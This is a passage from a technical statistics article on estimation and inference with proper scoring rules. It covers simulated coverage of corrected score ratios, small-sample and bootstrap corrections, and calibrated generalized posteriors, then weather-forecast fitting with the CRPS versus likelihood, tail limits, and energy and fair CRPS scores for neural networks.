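| Log | 94.2% | 93.9% | 30 |
| Density power, α = 0.25 | 93.7% | 100% | 24 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 90.6% | 100% | 17 |
| Density power, α = 1 | 83.0% | 100% | 7 |

With 5,000 data sets, a coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the decline in the ratio's coverage is not just simulation error. The last column, calculated from the model, suggests why coverage falls. At α = 1, the density power score weights each vector by its density. In 10 dimensions, densities vary so much that the few vectors nearest the centre dominate, and 30 vectors count for about as much as seven with equal weights. The large-sample approximation is poor with so little effective data. Pairwise likelihood does not weight vectors in this way, and its corrected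 ratio had 94.5% coverage.

The Wald result for the density power score probably comes from a calculation error. Even the nominal 90% intervals missed the true value in at most two of the 5,000 data sets, although Wald and corrected ratio intervals should agree in large samples. A missing factor of n could be the cause. The preprint's Wald formula is correct if J and K are totals over the sample, but with matrices for one observation it would make the intervals √30, or about 5.5, times too wide. Mameli and Ventura (2015), in *Higher-order asymptotics for scoring rules*, include the factor n and use matrices for one observation. They call the earlier Wald coverage unsatisfactory but do not suggest an error.

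The simulation used only one sample size, dimension and correlation, so it shows that the corrected ratio can fail with 30 observations, but not how many observations would be enough at α = 1.

### Simulations with outliers

Dawid and colleagues also simulated two models with contaminated data. In the first, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution are unknown. The second is a regression with an intercept, two slopes and a known error standard deviation of 1. In the contaminated versions, each error has a 5% chance of coming from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 instead of 1. These are the coverages of 95% regions for all the unknown parameters together at n = 30:

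| Method | Mean and σ, clean | Mean and σ, contaminated | Regression, clean | Regression, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 94.2% | 35.7% | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Corrected ratio, α = 0.25 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Corrected ratio, α = 1 | 93.1% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 94.3% |
| Wald, α = 0.25 | 94.5% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Wald, α = 1 | 93.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Wald, Huber's estimator | 95.4% | 91.5% | 95.4% | 91.0% |

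The corrected ratio here uses the factor with J⁻¹ and K⁻¹. Dividing by the average weight instead gives almost the same coverage in the regression, as expected, because J and K are both proportional to the same matrix of covariates and all the weights are therefore equal. When the mean and σ are both unknown, the two corrections differ in small samples. At α = 1 and n = 10, coverage on clean data is 87.2% with the J⁻¹ and K⁻¹ factor and 98.1% with the average weight.

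In the first model, the coverage of the likelihood ratio regions falls with more data, from 65.2% at n = 10 to 35.7% at n = 30. Maximum likelihood converges to 2.44, the standard deviation of the whole contaminated distribution, but a region counts as correct in the simulation only if it contains 1, the standard deviation of the clean part. 2.44 would be the right answer for a statistician who wants to describe all the data, including the outliers.

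The density power score also has a small bias here. At α = 0.25, its estimate of σ converges to 1.035. With 30 observations, this bias is about a fifth of a standard error and barely affects coverage. With 1,000 observations, it would be 1.3 standard errors, and a 95% interval for σ would cover 1 only about three quarters of the time.

In the regression, the likelihood ratio fails for a different reason. The outliers are symmetric, so maximum likelihood still converges to the right coefficients, but the errors have a variance of 5.95 instead of the assumed 1. J/K is therefore 5.95, and the coverage of the uncorrected ratio tends to 27%. Dividing the likelihood ratio by 5.95 would restore 95% coverage in large samples, with intervals 2.4 times as wide. Dawid and colleagues compare corrected density power ratios with an uncorrected likelihood ratio, so part of the advantage they find for density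 power comes from the correction rather than the score.

They also judge the Wald regions poor under contamination. This is somewhat harsh for the mean and σ, where the Wald region at α = 1 covers 93.1%. The regression results look unreliable. On clean data with α = 0.25, Wald coverage goes from 96.6% at n = 15 to 92.7% at n = 30 and 97.5% at n = 50, far more variation than simulation error can explain. In a similar regression with unknown σ, Mameli and Ventura found that Wald intervals were too narrow on clean data, covering 83.4% at n = 10 and 91.0% at n = 20, although with contaminated data they too covered almost 100%.

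### Better approximations for small samples

For one parameter, the *signed root* is the square root of the score ratio, with a plus sign if the estimate is above θ and a minus sign if it is below. Dividing it by √(J/K) makes it approximately standard normal, which is useful for one-sided tests. In small samples, however, the scaled root's mean is not exactly zero and its variance differs slightly from one.

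Mameli and Ventura derived formulas for both errors. Their correction subtracts the mean, which shrinks like 1/√n, and adjusts the variance by a term that shrinks like 1/n. The remaining error in the normal approximation is generally of order 1/n, but n^(−3/2) for the log score. The formulas involve expected products of the score's derivatives up to fourth order, so they are tedious to work out for models with many parameters.

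The improvement can be large. In the regression with unknown σ, Mameli and Ventura simulated 10,000 data sets for each sample size and calculated 95% intervals for one slope, using the density power score with α = 0.22:

| n | Wald | Corrected ratio | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.4% | 86.2% | 95.1% |
| 15 | 88.6% | 89.8% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 95.3% |

Maximum likelihood has the same weakness, with coverage of 88.7% at n = 10 before a similar correction and 95.3% after it.

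Mameli and Ventura also fitted a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal θ. With five observations, the small-sample correction raised the coverage of the Hyvärinen score's interval from 90.4% to 94.2%. The correction did not compensate for a wrong model, however. With 5% contamination, the corrected interval's coverage fell from 91.8% with five observations to 89.0% with 20, while coverage for the density power score stayed near 94%.

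Their third example, a log-gamma distribution, is less convincing. Before the small-sample correction, coverage gets further from 95% as the sample grows, rising from 98.8% at n = 10 to 99.9% at n = 20. The figures are also identical for the Hyvärinen and density power scores. Both results suggest an error in the uncorrected figures, so the apparent improvement from the correction is weak evidence.

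Coverage also doesn't measure precision. In the regression with 10% contamination, the outliers had mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The likelihood interval with a small-sample correction still covered the slope 95.8% of the time at n = 20, compared with 95.0% for the density power score. But the outliers raise the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to about 31, so the likelihood interval must be far wider than the one from the density power score. Mameli and Ventura report only coverage, so their results don't show the main benefit of the robust score in this example.

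Mameli, Musio and Ventura (2017), in *Bootstrap adjustments of signed scoring rule root statistics*, replace the formulas with simulation. To test a particular slope, their *parametric bootstrap* works as follows:

1. Fix the slope at the value to be tested and estimate the other parameters.
2. Simulate many new data sets from this fitted model.
3. Calculate the signed root for each simulated data set.
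4. Subtract the mean of these roots from the original signed root and divide by their standard deviation.

The interval contains every slope that the test does not reject. With 500 simulated data sets per test, the density power intervals had coverage of 95.5% at n = 10 and 94.8% at n = 30, close to the results from the formulas. The Hyvärinen intervals were too wide, with coverage of 97.6% and 96.1%. The method was less accurate when the data were simulated with the estimated slope instead of the slope under test.

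Mameli and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear regression based on 27 measurements of calcium uptake by cells, and the density power intervals had 94.9% coverage. *Prepivoting composite score statistics by weighted bootstrap iteration* (2013) also uses a bootstrap for composite likelihoods, because the usual approximations can give coverage far from the intended level.

### Posteriors built from scores

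A Bayesian statistician multiplies a prior distribution π(θ) by the likelihood to get a *posterior* distribution, which describes what is known about θ after seeing the data. Replacing the log-likelihood with the total score gives

π(θ) exp{S(θ)}.

In *Generalized Bayesian likelihood-free inference*, Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta use such posteriors for models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood cannot be evaluated.

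In a large sample, this posterior is approximately normal around θ̂ with variance 1/(nK), because K determines how quickly the total score falls away from its peak. The sampling variance of the estimate is J/(nK²), so the posterior variance is wrong by a factor of J/K, just like the uncorrected score ratio. For 100 observations of rainfall with σ = 20 mm, the CRPS posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.60 mm, while the standard error is 2.05 mm. Recording the same rainfall in centimetres raises the posterior standard deviation to 1.88 mm.

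Giummolè, Mameli and colleagues (2019), in *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules*, correct this by evaluating the score at a different point,

θ* = θ̂ + C(θ − θ̂), where CᵀKC = G.

Near the peak, the total score at θ* falls off as ½n(θ − θ̂)ᵀCᵀKC(θ − θ̂). The condition on C makes this equal to ½n(θ − θ̂)ᵀG(θ − θ̂), so the posterior has the correct variance, G⁻¹/n. The peak stays at θ̂. With one parameter, C is √(K/J). In the rainfall example, C is 0.29, which widens the posterior by a factor of 3.4, from 0.60 to 2.05 mm.

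Giummolè and colleagues illustrate the correction with 50 simulated directions, such as wind directions, clustered around a known angle. They use the Hyvärinen score to estimate the concentration κ, whose true value is 3. The uncorrected posterior is visibly too narrow, while the corrected one is similar in shape to the posterior based on the likelihood. The large-sample formulas show the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.27 without the correction, 0.57 with it and 0.52 for the likelihood. The example uses only one data set, so it does not measure coverage.

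They also derive a default prior, proportional to the square root of the determinant of G. In the directions example with small samples or κ near zero, the common prior 1/κ can put too much weight near zero or give a posterior that does not integrate to 1. Their prior avoids this problem in the cases they tried.

A simpler approach multiplies the total score by a *learning rate* η. With one parameter, η = K/J gives the correct variance. With several parameters, a single η cannot correct all the variances, as *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) points out. For a normal model fitted with the CRPS, an η that is right for the mean makes the posterior standard deviation of σ 1.8 times too large. *Location–Scale Calibration* instead transforms the posterior draws with a matrix. In its simulations, coverage then hardly depends on η, though the coverage figures have a standard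 error of about 1.5 percentage points because they come from 200 data sets.

Several recent methods nevertheless choose a single η, which is simple and can be enough when only one quantity matters. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) chooses η to bring the posterior as close as possible to the normal distribution with the sandwich covariance, and reports coverage generally close to the intended level. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) chooses η by giving the observations random weights and checking how often the resulting intervals cover the original estimate. This second method is designed to give correct coverage on average over the parameters, so individual intervals can still be too narrow or too wide.

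Matching the variance is also not enough by itself. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) proves that the intervals reach their intended coverage in large samples if, in addition, the estimate and the posterior quantiles that form the ends of the interval are both approximately normal.

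## Weather forecasts: what each score estimates when the model is wrong

Weather archives can hold hundreds of thousands of forecasts, enough to make random error small when estimating a few parameters. If two proper scores still give clearly different estimates, the model is probably wrong.

### Each score has its own target

When the true distribution Q lies outside the model, the estimate converges to the pseudo-true parameter θ*, the value whose distribution has the smallest divergence from Q. Different scores have different divergences, so they generally have different pseudo-true parameters.

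Suppose temperature errors follow a *logistic distribution*, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, with centre 0 and scale 1 degree. A statistician fits a normal distribution to them. By symmetry, the log score and the CRPS both put the mean at 0. For the standard deviation, the log score's mean gradient is zero when σ² equals the true variance, so σ* = π/√3 = 1.81 degrees. The CRPS requires the mean of 2φ(Y/σ) to equal 1/√π, and solving this numerically gives σ* = 1.70 degrees. More data will not close the gap. The two fits also have different faults:

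| Nominal coverage of the forecast interval | True coverage, log score fit | True coverage, CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The CRPS fit is better in the middle of the distribution and worse in the tails.

The Godambe formula still gives the variance of each estimate around its own target, because s has mean zero at θ*. J and K are now averages under the true distribution, evaluated at θ*. The identity K = E[s uᵀ] requires a correct model, and the precision advantage of maximum likelihood depends on that identity. In the logistic example with 1,000 observations, the standard error of σ is 0.051 for maximum likelihood and 0.047 for the CRPS. Calculating the maximum likelihood standard error from the curvature K alone would give 0.041.

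### One spread factor for pressure forecasts

Weather services run a forecasting model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting forecasts form an *ensemble*, and their spread gives an idea of how uncertain the forecast is. Gneiting and Raftery studied a five-member ensemble from the University of Washington that predicted sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest 48 hours ahead. Their data from January to June 2000 contain 16,015 records, each with five forecasts and the pressure later observed.

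The ensemble's spread was too small for its errors. The root-mean-square error of its mean was 3.30 millibars, 1.55 times the square root of its average variance, which was 2.13 millibars. Gneiting and Raftery therefore used a normal forecast centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's. They calculated each average score for values of r up to 5 and found the best r for each score.

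The last column of the table comes from a much simpler example, in which forecast errors always have a standard deviation of 3 millibars. The ensemble's standard deviation is 2 millibars in 90% of cases and 0.5 millibars in the other 10%, when the members happen to agree.

| Score | Best r, pressure data | Best r, simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.41 | 2.37 |
| Quadratic (continuous Brier) | 2.18 | 1.95 |
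| Spherical | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| CRPS | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Linear (improper) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability (improper) | 0.02 | 0 |

The linear score is the forecast density at the observed pressure, and the probability score is the forecast probability of a pressure within 1 millibar of it. Maximizing either score leads to forecasts with almost no spread. With r = 0.05, a typical forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars, but its error is usually a few millibars. If the errors are normal with standard deviation τ and the ensemble's standard deviation is σ, the expected linear score is 1/√(2π(r²σ² + τ²)), which is highest at r = 0.

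All four proper scores give an r above 1, so they agree that the ensemble is too narrow, but they disagree about how much. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high value for the log score to cases in which the ensemble's spread collapses. The gradients show how each score treats these cases. Let e be the error of the ensemble mean and z = e/(rσ). Apart from factors that are the same for every record, the gradients with respect to r are:

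- **Log:** z² − 1
- **Quadratic:** [2(z² − 1)φ(z) + 1/(2√π)]/σ
- **Spherical:** (z² − ½)φ(z)/√σ
- **CRPS:** σ[1/√π − 2φ(z)]

For the log score, setting the sum to zero makes r² the average of (e/σ)². A record with an error of 3 millibars and an ensemble standard deviation of 0.1 millibars contributes a term of 900 to this average, as much as about 155 typical records combined. For the CRPS, the factor σ gives such a record very little weight, and the bracket never exceeds 0.56. The quadratic and spherical scores both give narrow ensembles extra weight, but the quadratic score limits the effect of a large z, and the spherical score's gradient approaches zero when z is very large.

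The scores fall in the same order in the simple example as in the real data, so low-spread cases are enough to explain the order. The real forecasts probably had other faults too. The 50% forecast intervals had correct coverage at r = 1.78, but the 90% intervals had it at r = 2.11. The *interval score*, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises observations outside them in proportion to how far outside they fall, was best at r = 1.56 for the 50% intervals and r = 1.72 for the 90% intervals. With a correct model and this much data, all these values would be close together.

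A pseudo-true parameter also depends on the conditions under which the data were collected. If low-spread cases made up 5% of the simple example instead of 10%, the best r would fall from 2.37 to 1.98 for the log score, but only from 1.56 to 1.53 for the CRPS. An estimate from one season may therefore be wrong for the next, even if it is precise.

### CRPS and likelihood on real forecasts

A better model would keep the forecast wide even when the ensemble members agree. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, used a normal distribution with

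mean a + b₁X₁ + … + b₅X₅ and variance c + dS²,

where X₁ to X₅ are the five forecasts and S² is their variance. The constant c prevents the forecast variance from collapsing when S² is small. In one fit, for 25 May 2000, c was 5.74 and d was 0.00, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 millibars whatever the spread.

They applied the model to pressure and surface temperature from the same ensemble. They fitted the parameters for each forecast to the 40 most recent days with data and tested the forecasts on 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000. The table gives the scores as rewards.

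| Variable and fitting method | Average CRPS | Average log score | Coverage of 66.7% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, likelihood | −1.394 | −2.327 | 68.1% | 4.92 mb |
| Pressure, CRPS | −1.393 | −2.326 | 65.9% | 4.71 mb |
| Temperature, likelihood | −1.615 | −2.490 | 72.7% | 5.92 degrees |
| Temperature, CRPS | −1.606 | −2.487 | 68.6% | 5.43 degrees |

Gneiting and colleagues conclude that the CRPS fit clearly performed better. For temperature, its intervals were 8% narrower and their coverage was much closer to 66.7%. But the average scores differ by only 0.1% of the CRPS for pressure and 0.6% for temperature. They also report no standard errors for the comparison, and 39 days of weather in one region is a small sample, no matter how many stations report each day.

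The CRPS fit also had a slightly better log score on the test data, although maximum likelihood by definition has the best log score on the training data. Outliers may be part of the reason, since a few bad forecasts in a 40-day window can cause maximum likelihood to choose too wide a distribution. The weather also changes between training and testing. For pressure, the forecasts improved as the window grew to about 30 days, changed little up to 45 days and then slowly got worse, which Gneiting and colleagues attribute to seasonal changes in the forecasting model's bias.

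Many meteorologists adopted CRPS fitting after this study. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) investigated why CRPS fitting and maximum likelihood give different results. They used temperatures from 11 stations in central Europe between 2011 and 2016 and a 50-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Forecasts from 6 to 96 hours ahead gave 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations. They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time, 311 in all, and tested each on data left out of the fit.

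Each regression used the normal, the logistic and *Student's t*, which has an extra parameter for how heavy the tails are. With the normal distribution, maximum likelihood and the CRPS fit disagreed. At an Alpine station, the 90% intervals from maximum likelihood contained too many observations at some lead times, and those from the CRPS fit too few. The CRPS fit was better calibrated in the middle of the distribution but missed more observations in the tails, much like the normal fit to logistic errors.

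With Student's t, the two methods gave almost the same forecasts at that station, and both were well calibrated. Across all stations and lead times, switching from the normal to Student's t improved the average CRPS in 80% of the regressions fitted with the CRPS and 86% of those fitted by likelihood. It improved the log score in 93% and 97%, respectively. But for forecasts 18 hours ahead, the tails of Student's t were too heavy, and the logistic distribution was almost perfectly calibrated.

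Gebetsberger and colleagues also found that, on average, each method did better on the score used to fit it, whereas in the earlier study the CRPS fit did better on both scores. They recommend neither method over the other and advise forecasters to look for a better distribution when the two disagree.

Their simulation supports this advice. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated 5,000 forecasts and logistic observations, with errors similar to those at the Alpine station. When they fitted the correct logistic model, maximum likelihood and CRPS minimization both recovered the true coefficients, and maximum likelihood was slightly more precise. When they fitted a normal model, both methods still recovered the coefficients for the mean, but maximum likelihood gave a larger standard deviation. Increasing the sample to 50,000 did not remove the normal model's calibration errors.

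The gap between the two estimates can be used to test the model if we know how large a gap chance alone could produce. When the model is correct, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is uncorrelated with the gap in large samples, because E[u sᵀ] = K. The variance of the gap is therefore the variance of the other estimate minus that of the maximum likelihood estimate. For the standard deviation of a normal distribution, this is (0.619 − 0.5)σ²/n. With 1,000 observations and σ near 1.75 degrees, the gap has a standard error of 0.019 degrees, so the gap of 0.11 degrees in the logistic example would be strong evidence against the normal model.

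Agreement is weaker evidence, since both methods can be wrong in the same way. In the simulation, their estimates of the mean agreed even though the normal model was wrong. Forecasts for nearby stations on the same day have related errors, and a test that treats them as independent will find significant gaps too often.

### Proper scores can disagree about which forecast is better

Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first, so the order of two wrong forecasts can depend on the score, even with unlimited data. In the logistic example, the normal forecast with σ = 1.81 has a better expected log score than the one with σ = 1.70, by 0.0045, but its expected CRPS is worse by 0.001 degrees.

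Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows when proper scores can rank two forecasters differently. All proper scores give the same ranking if both forecasters use correct models without estimation error and one knows everything the other knows (nested information). If any of these conditions fails, the ranking generally depends on the score.

Nested information is enough because the function G from the tangent construction is convex. If a forecaster always states the correct probability p given what she knows, her expected score is the average of G(p). Extra information splits some of her forecasts into higher and lower ones with the same average. Since G is convex for every proper score, this split cannot lower her expected score.

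Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can rank differently under different proper scoring rules when neither has all the information the other has. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Anna forecasts a 20% chance of rain on half the days and 80% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. Ben knows in advance whether each day will be wet or dry for 30% of days, half of them wet, and forecasts 50% on the rest.

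| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.160 | −0.500 |
| Ben | −0.175 | −0.485 |

Anna does better on the Brier score and Ben does better on the log score. Neither score is wrong. The log score gives more weight to decisions that depend on probabilities near 0 or 1, so Ben's certainty counts for more there. Anna is more useful to someone who needs a moderately good forecast every day. Waghmare and Ziegel argue that such disagreements are unavoidable and that the score should therefore suit the application.

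Estimation error can have the same effect. One method may estimate the mean more precisely and another the standard deviation, and scores weight these two errors differently because each has its own K. If two fitted forecasts differ only slightly in score, their ranking may therefore reverse under another score.

### Which score to use for fitting

A meteorological service that judges its forecasts by the CRPS has a simple reason to fit its model with the CRPS too. In a large enough sample, this fit has the best expected CRPS that the model allows. If the model is wrong, maximum likelihood usually converges to other parameters, which give a slightly worse expected CRPS. More data reduce estimation error but do not remove this difference.

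The loss is often small. In the logistic example it is 0.001 degrees, or 0.1% of the expected CRPS, similar to the difference that Gneiting and colleagues found for pressure. But the loss from fitting with the CRPS can be even smaller. When a normal model is right, the additional estimation error adds 0.030σ/n, or 0.054/n degrees at σ = 1.81. An advantage of 0.001 degrees would offset this with about 50 observations. Models with more parameters would need more data.

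When errors have heavy tails, CRPS estimates may be no less precise than estimates from the normal likelihood. For the logistic errors, the variance of the estimated mean is about 3.0/n with the CRPS and 3.29/n with the normal likelihood, which is the wrong likelihood for these errors.

Likewise, a forecaster judged by the log score should generally fit by maximum likelihood, which optimizes that score, if there is plenty of reliable data. In the logistic example, the CRPS fit would score 0.0045 worse per forecast on the log score. But if the training period is short and includes some very bad forecasts, the CRPS fit can do better even on the log score, as it did in the study by Gneiting and colleagues.

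Maximum likelihood is a better choice than minimising the CRPS when the model is nearly right, data are scarce, or the spread matters more than the centre. It can also be better when the aim is to estimate a quantity rather than to forecast. A normal likelihood recovers the true mean and variance of any distribution with a finite variance, whereas fitting a normal distribution to logistic errors by minimising the CRPS underestimates the standard deviation by 6%. The CRPS is safer when the data contain occasional gross errors or collapsed ensembles and the forecasts are mainly for ordinary weather. It is less suitable when a few narrow ensembles give real evidence that the forecasts are overconfident.

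*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that different scores typically favour different imperfect fits and may need different amounts of data.

The weather studies support improving the model more strongly than preferring either score. A heavier-tailed distribution improved most of the temperature regressions, whichever score the meteorologists used to fit them. In practice, a forecaster can fit the model with each score and compare the parameters and the calibration on new data. If the results differ, the forecaster can try another distribution or formula for the spread. If no available model removes the difference, the forecaster should choose the score based on how the forecasts will be used.

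### Extreme tails

Average scores provide very little information about the far tails. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that expected scores cannot reliably distinguish properties such as the *extreme value index*, which describes how fast the probability of ever larger outcomes falls. No scoring function has the true index as its unique best answer. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, under weak conditions, for any true distribution, a forecast can have a different kind of tail and still have a divergence as close to zero as one likes.

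A forecast can have a nearly optimal expected score and still have the wrong kind of tail. Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution, and the forecast is a mixture that gives 99.9% weight to that distribution and 0.1% to Student's t with two degrees of freedom. The true probability of an outcome above 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, but the forecast probability is about 1 in 200,000. The forecast density is at least 0.999 times the true density everywhere, so the expected log score is worse by at most −log 0.999, or about 0.001. The expected CRPS is worse by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Reducing the weight on Student's t brings both losses closer to zero, but any positive weight leaves the forecast with a power-law tail instead of a normal one.

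Some errors in the tails do have a large effect on the log score. If the data come from the mixture and the forecast is standard normal, the expected log score is minus infinity, because the t distribution with two degrees of freedom has infinite variance. The CRPS divergence is symmetric, so it is still only 2 × 10⁻⁸. A forecast can therefore have a good average CRPS and dangerously underestimate rare extremes.

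Forecasters can give more weight to important outcomes, for example by integrating the CRPS only over high rainfall thresholds. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such weighted scores are useful for evaluation but that few people have used them for estimation. Weighting can improve forecasts of heavy rain that occurs often enough to appear in the data. Neither weighting nor combining several scores overcomes the limit for the far tail.

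A parametric model can still estimate the tail. In a generalized extreme value distribution, for instance, the shape parameter affects moderate outcomes as well as extreme ones, so fitting with a proper score can recover it if the model is right. The far-tail estimate is then extrapolated from more ordinary observations. An engineer who needs the rainfall expected once in 1,000 years has to justify that extrapolation separately, such as with physical arguments or a closer study of the largest observations.

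## Neural networks trained on proper scores

The regression models for weather forecasts had only a few coefficients. A neural network can replace their formulas, taking the covariates x as input and returning, say, the mean and standard deviation of a normal forecast. Its weights make up θ, and training adjusts them to raise the average score. This is still optimum score estimation, but θ may have hundreds of millions of components, and most of the results about the error in θ no longer apply.

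### The weights and the forecasts

Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, forecasts a normal outcome with mean abx and known standard deviation σ. If the true slope is 2, the pairs (a, b) = (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) both give the right forecasts, as do infinitely many others. With the CRPS, the sensitivity matrix K is E[x²]/(σ√π) times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is zero, so K has no inverse and the variance formula K⁻¹JK⁻¹/n cannot be used. More data do not help, because no single pair is the true one. The slope ab is still identifiable, and its estimate converges to 2 with the usual standard error.

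Larger networks have many freedoms of this kind. A common type of hidden unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves every forecast unchanged, so K is singular. Swapping two hidden units also leaves every forecast unchanged, but it moves the parameters to a separate point, so it would not make K singular by itself.

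As in regression, a strictly proper score has its best expected value only at the true conditional distributions. A network can recover these distributions only if it is flexible enough to approximate them closely, the optimiser finds weights with nearly the best average score, and the average score on the training data is a good guide to the score on new data. Large networks easily violate the last condition by memorising the training data. With the log score, a network can even reproduce the spikes of the normal mixture by predicting each training outcome exactly and shrinking σ towards zero.

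### Bounds on the expected CRPS

Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, split the expected CRPS that a fitted model loses into two parts. The *approximation error* is the loss of the best forecasts the model can produce, compared with the truth. The *estimation error* is the further loss from choosing the weights with a finite sample. Their main result bounds the second part for n independent observations and k weights. On average, the estimation error is at most

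2 √(c log(2nᵏ)/n), with c = 64(β₁² + β₂²),

once n is large enough. The constants β₁ and β₂ describe the tails of the outcomes and of the forecasts' average size, and neither may have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The weights must lie in a closed and bounded set, and a small change in them may change the forecasts only by a proportionate amount. Dombry and Zaoui show that networks giving the location and spread of a forecast meet these conditions if the inputs are bounded and the hidden units respond smoothly enough.

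The bound goes to zero as n grows, but it is too loose to show how much data a network needs. A network with five inputs and ten hidden units has 82 weights in this setup. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and 10,000 observations, the bound is 6.2. If the outcomes are standard normal, a forecaster who always predicts 0 has a total expected loss of only 0.80. The bound falls to 0.1 only at about 76 million observations.

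The guarantee is weaker still if the outcomes have heavier tails, with only p finite moments. The bound then shrinks like n to the power −p/(2(p + k)). For p = 4 and k = 82 weights, halving the bound takes about nine trillion times as much data. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors can be much smaller. In a smooth, correct model with a few identifiable parameters, the loss from estimation shrinks like 1/n.

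A second result of Dombry and Zaoui is more useful for large networks. Suppose we train M networks and keep the one with the best average CRPS on N new observations. The expected loss from not picking the best of them is at most 8√(C log(2M)/N), where C again depends on the tails. With M = 10, N = 10,000 and C = 2, this is 0.20, however many weights the networks have. The bound supports the common practice of choosing between networks on held-out data, but it does not show whether the best of them is close to the truth. The experiments in the paper used nearest neighbours and random forests, so they do not test the bounds on networks.

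### Kernel and energy scores

Many networks represent the forecast distribution only through samples. They take random noise as an extra input and output one possible outcome, so each new noise input gives another draw. The density of these draws is usually hard to calculate and may not exist. For example, if a network turns 32 random numbers into a weather map with millions of values, the possible maps form a thin surface in the space of all maps, so the draws have no density and the log score is undefined.

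*Kernel scores* need only draws. Choose a function h(x, x′) that measures how different two outcomes are, and let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast P. As a reward, the score is

S(P, y) = ½E h(X, X′) − E h(X, y).

The first term rewards draws that differ from each other, and the second rewards draws close to the outcome. The score is proper if h is symmetric and *conditionally negative definite*, meaning that ΣΣ a_i a_j h(x_i, x_j) is never positive when the weights a_i sum to zero. A somewhat stronger condition makes it strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel show that if forecasts may put all their probability on one point, then under mild conditions scores of this form are the only proper scores with a symmetric divergence.

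The *energy score* takes h to be the distance between two outcomes, raised to a power β between 0 and 2. In one dimension with β = 1, it is the CRPS. At β = 2, it reduces to the negative squared error of the forecast mean, which does not depend on the forecast's spread.

The energy score is strictly proper for outcomes with many components, but it responds weakly to errors in their correlation. For example, suppose one forecast treats two normal variables with standard deviation 1 as independent when their correlation is 0.8. Another forecast, for two such variables that are independent, gets the independence right but has one mean wrong by 1.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.51 in both cases. The divergence of the energy score with β = 1 is 0.025 for the wrong correlation and 0.22 for the wrong mean, so correcting the mean would reduce a network's expected training loss about nine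 times as much as correcting the correlation.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the *variogram score* as a remedy. It compares the differences between pairs of components in the forecast with those in the observation. However, adding the same constant to every component leaves these differences unchanged, so this score cannot replace the energy score on its own.

### A bias from using too few draws

With m independent draws X_1 to X_m, the energy score has the unbiased estimate

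[1/(2m(m − 1))] ΣΣ ‖X_i − X_j‖^β − (1/m) Σ ‖X_i − y‖^β.

Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as losses, but their version of this formula for networks has the sign of a reward, as here. Minimising it would push the draws away from the outcome. A convenient check is to set β = 1 in one dimension, which should give the same signs as the CRPS formula with two draws.

The double sum has m² terms, of which m are zero because they compare a draw with itself. Dividing by 2m² instead of 2m(m − 1) therefore shrinks the reward for spread by a factor of (m − 1)/m. The resulting score is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives probability 1/m to each draw, but it is a biased estimate of the CRPS of the distribution that produced the draws.

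Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network has only to learn the standard deviation s. Then E|X − Y| = √(2/π) √(1 + s²) and E|X − X′| = 2s/√π. With r = (m − 1)/m, the expected value of the biased score is

rs/√π − √(2/π) √(1 + s²).

Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives s² = r²/(2 − r²), where s is the fitted standard deviation. With two draws, r = 0.5 and s = 0.38, so 90% intervals contain only 47% of outcomes. More training data would not help, because the expected score is highest at the wrong standard deviation.

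| Draws m | Dividing by 2m² | Dividing by 2m(m − 1) | Almost fair, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.00 |

Meteorologists call the unbiased version the *fair CRPS*. With two draws, the score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is minus the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. If the draws are 0 and 2 mm of rain, an outcome of 1 mm scores 0 and an outcome of 10 mm scores −8. A very wide distribution is still penalized, because the draws are independent and often both land far away on the same side of the outcome.

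Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that if all draws but one equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without changing the fair CRPS. They feared that this would happen more often in the low-precision arithmetic used to train large networks. Their *almost fair CRPS*, in the last column of the table, is α times the fair version plus 1 − α times the biased one. It has a small bias, but it penalizes stray draws.

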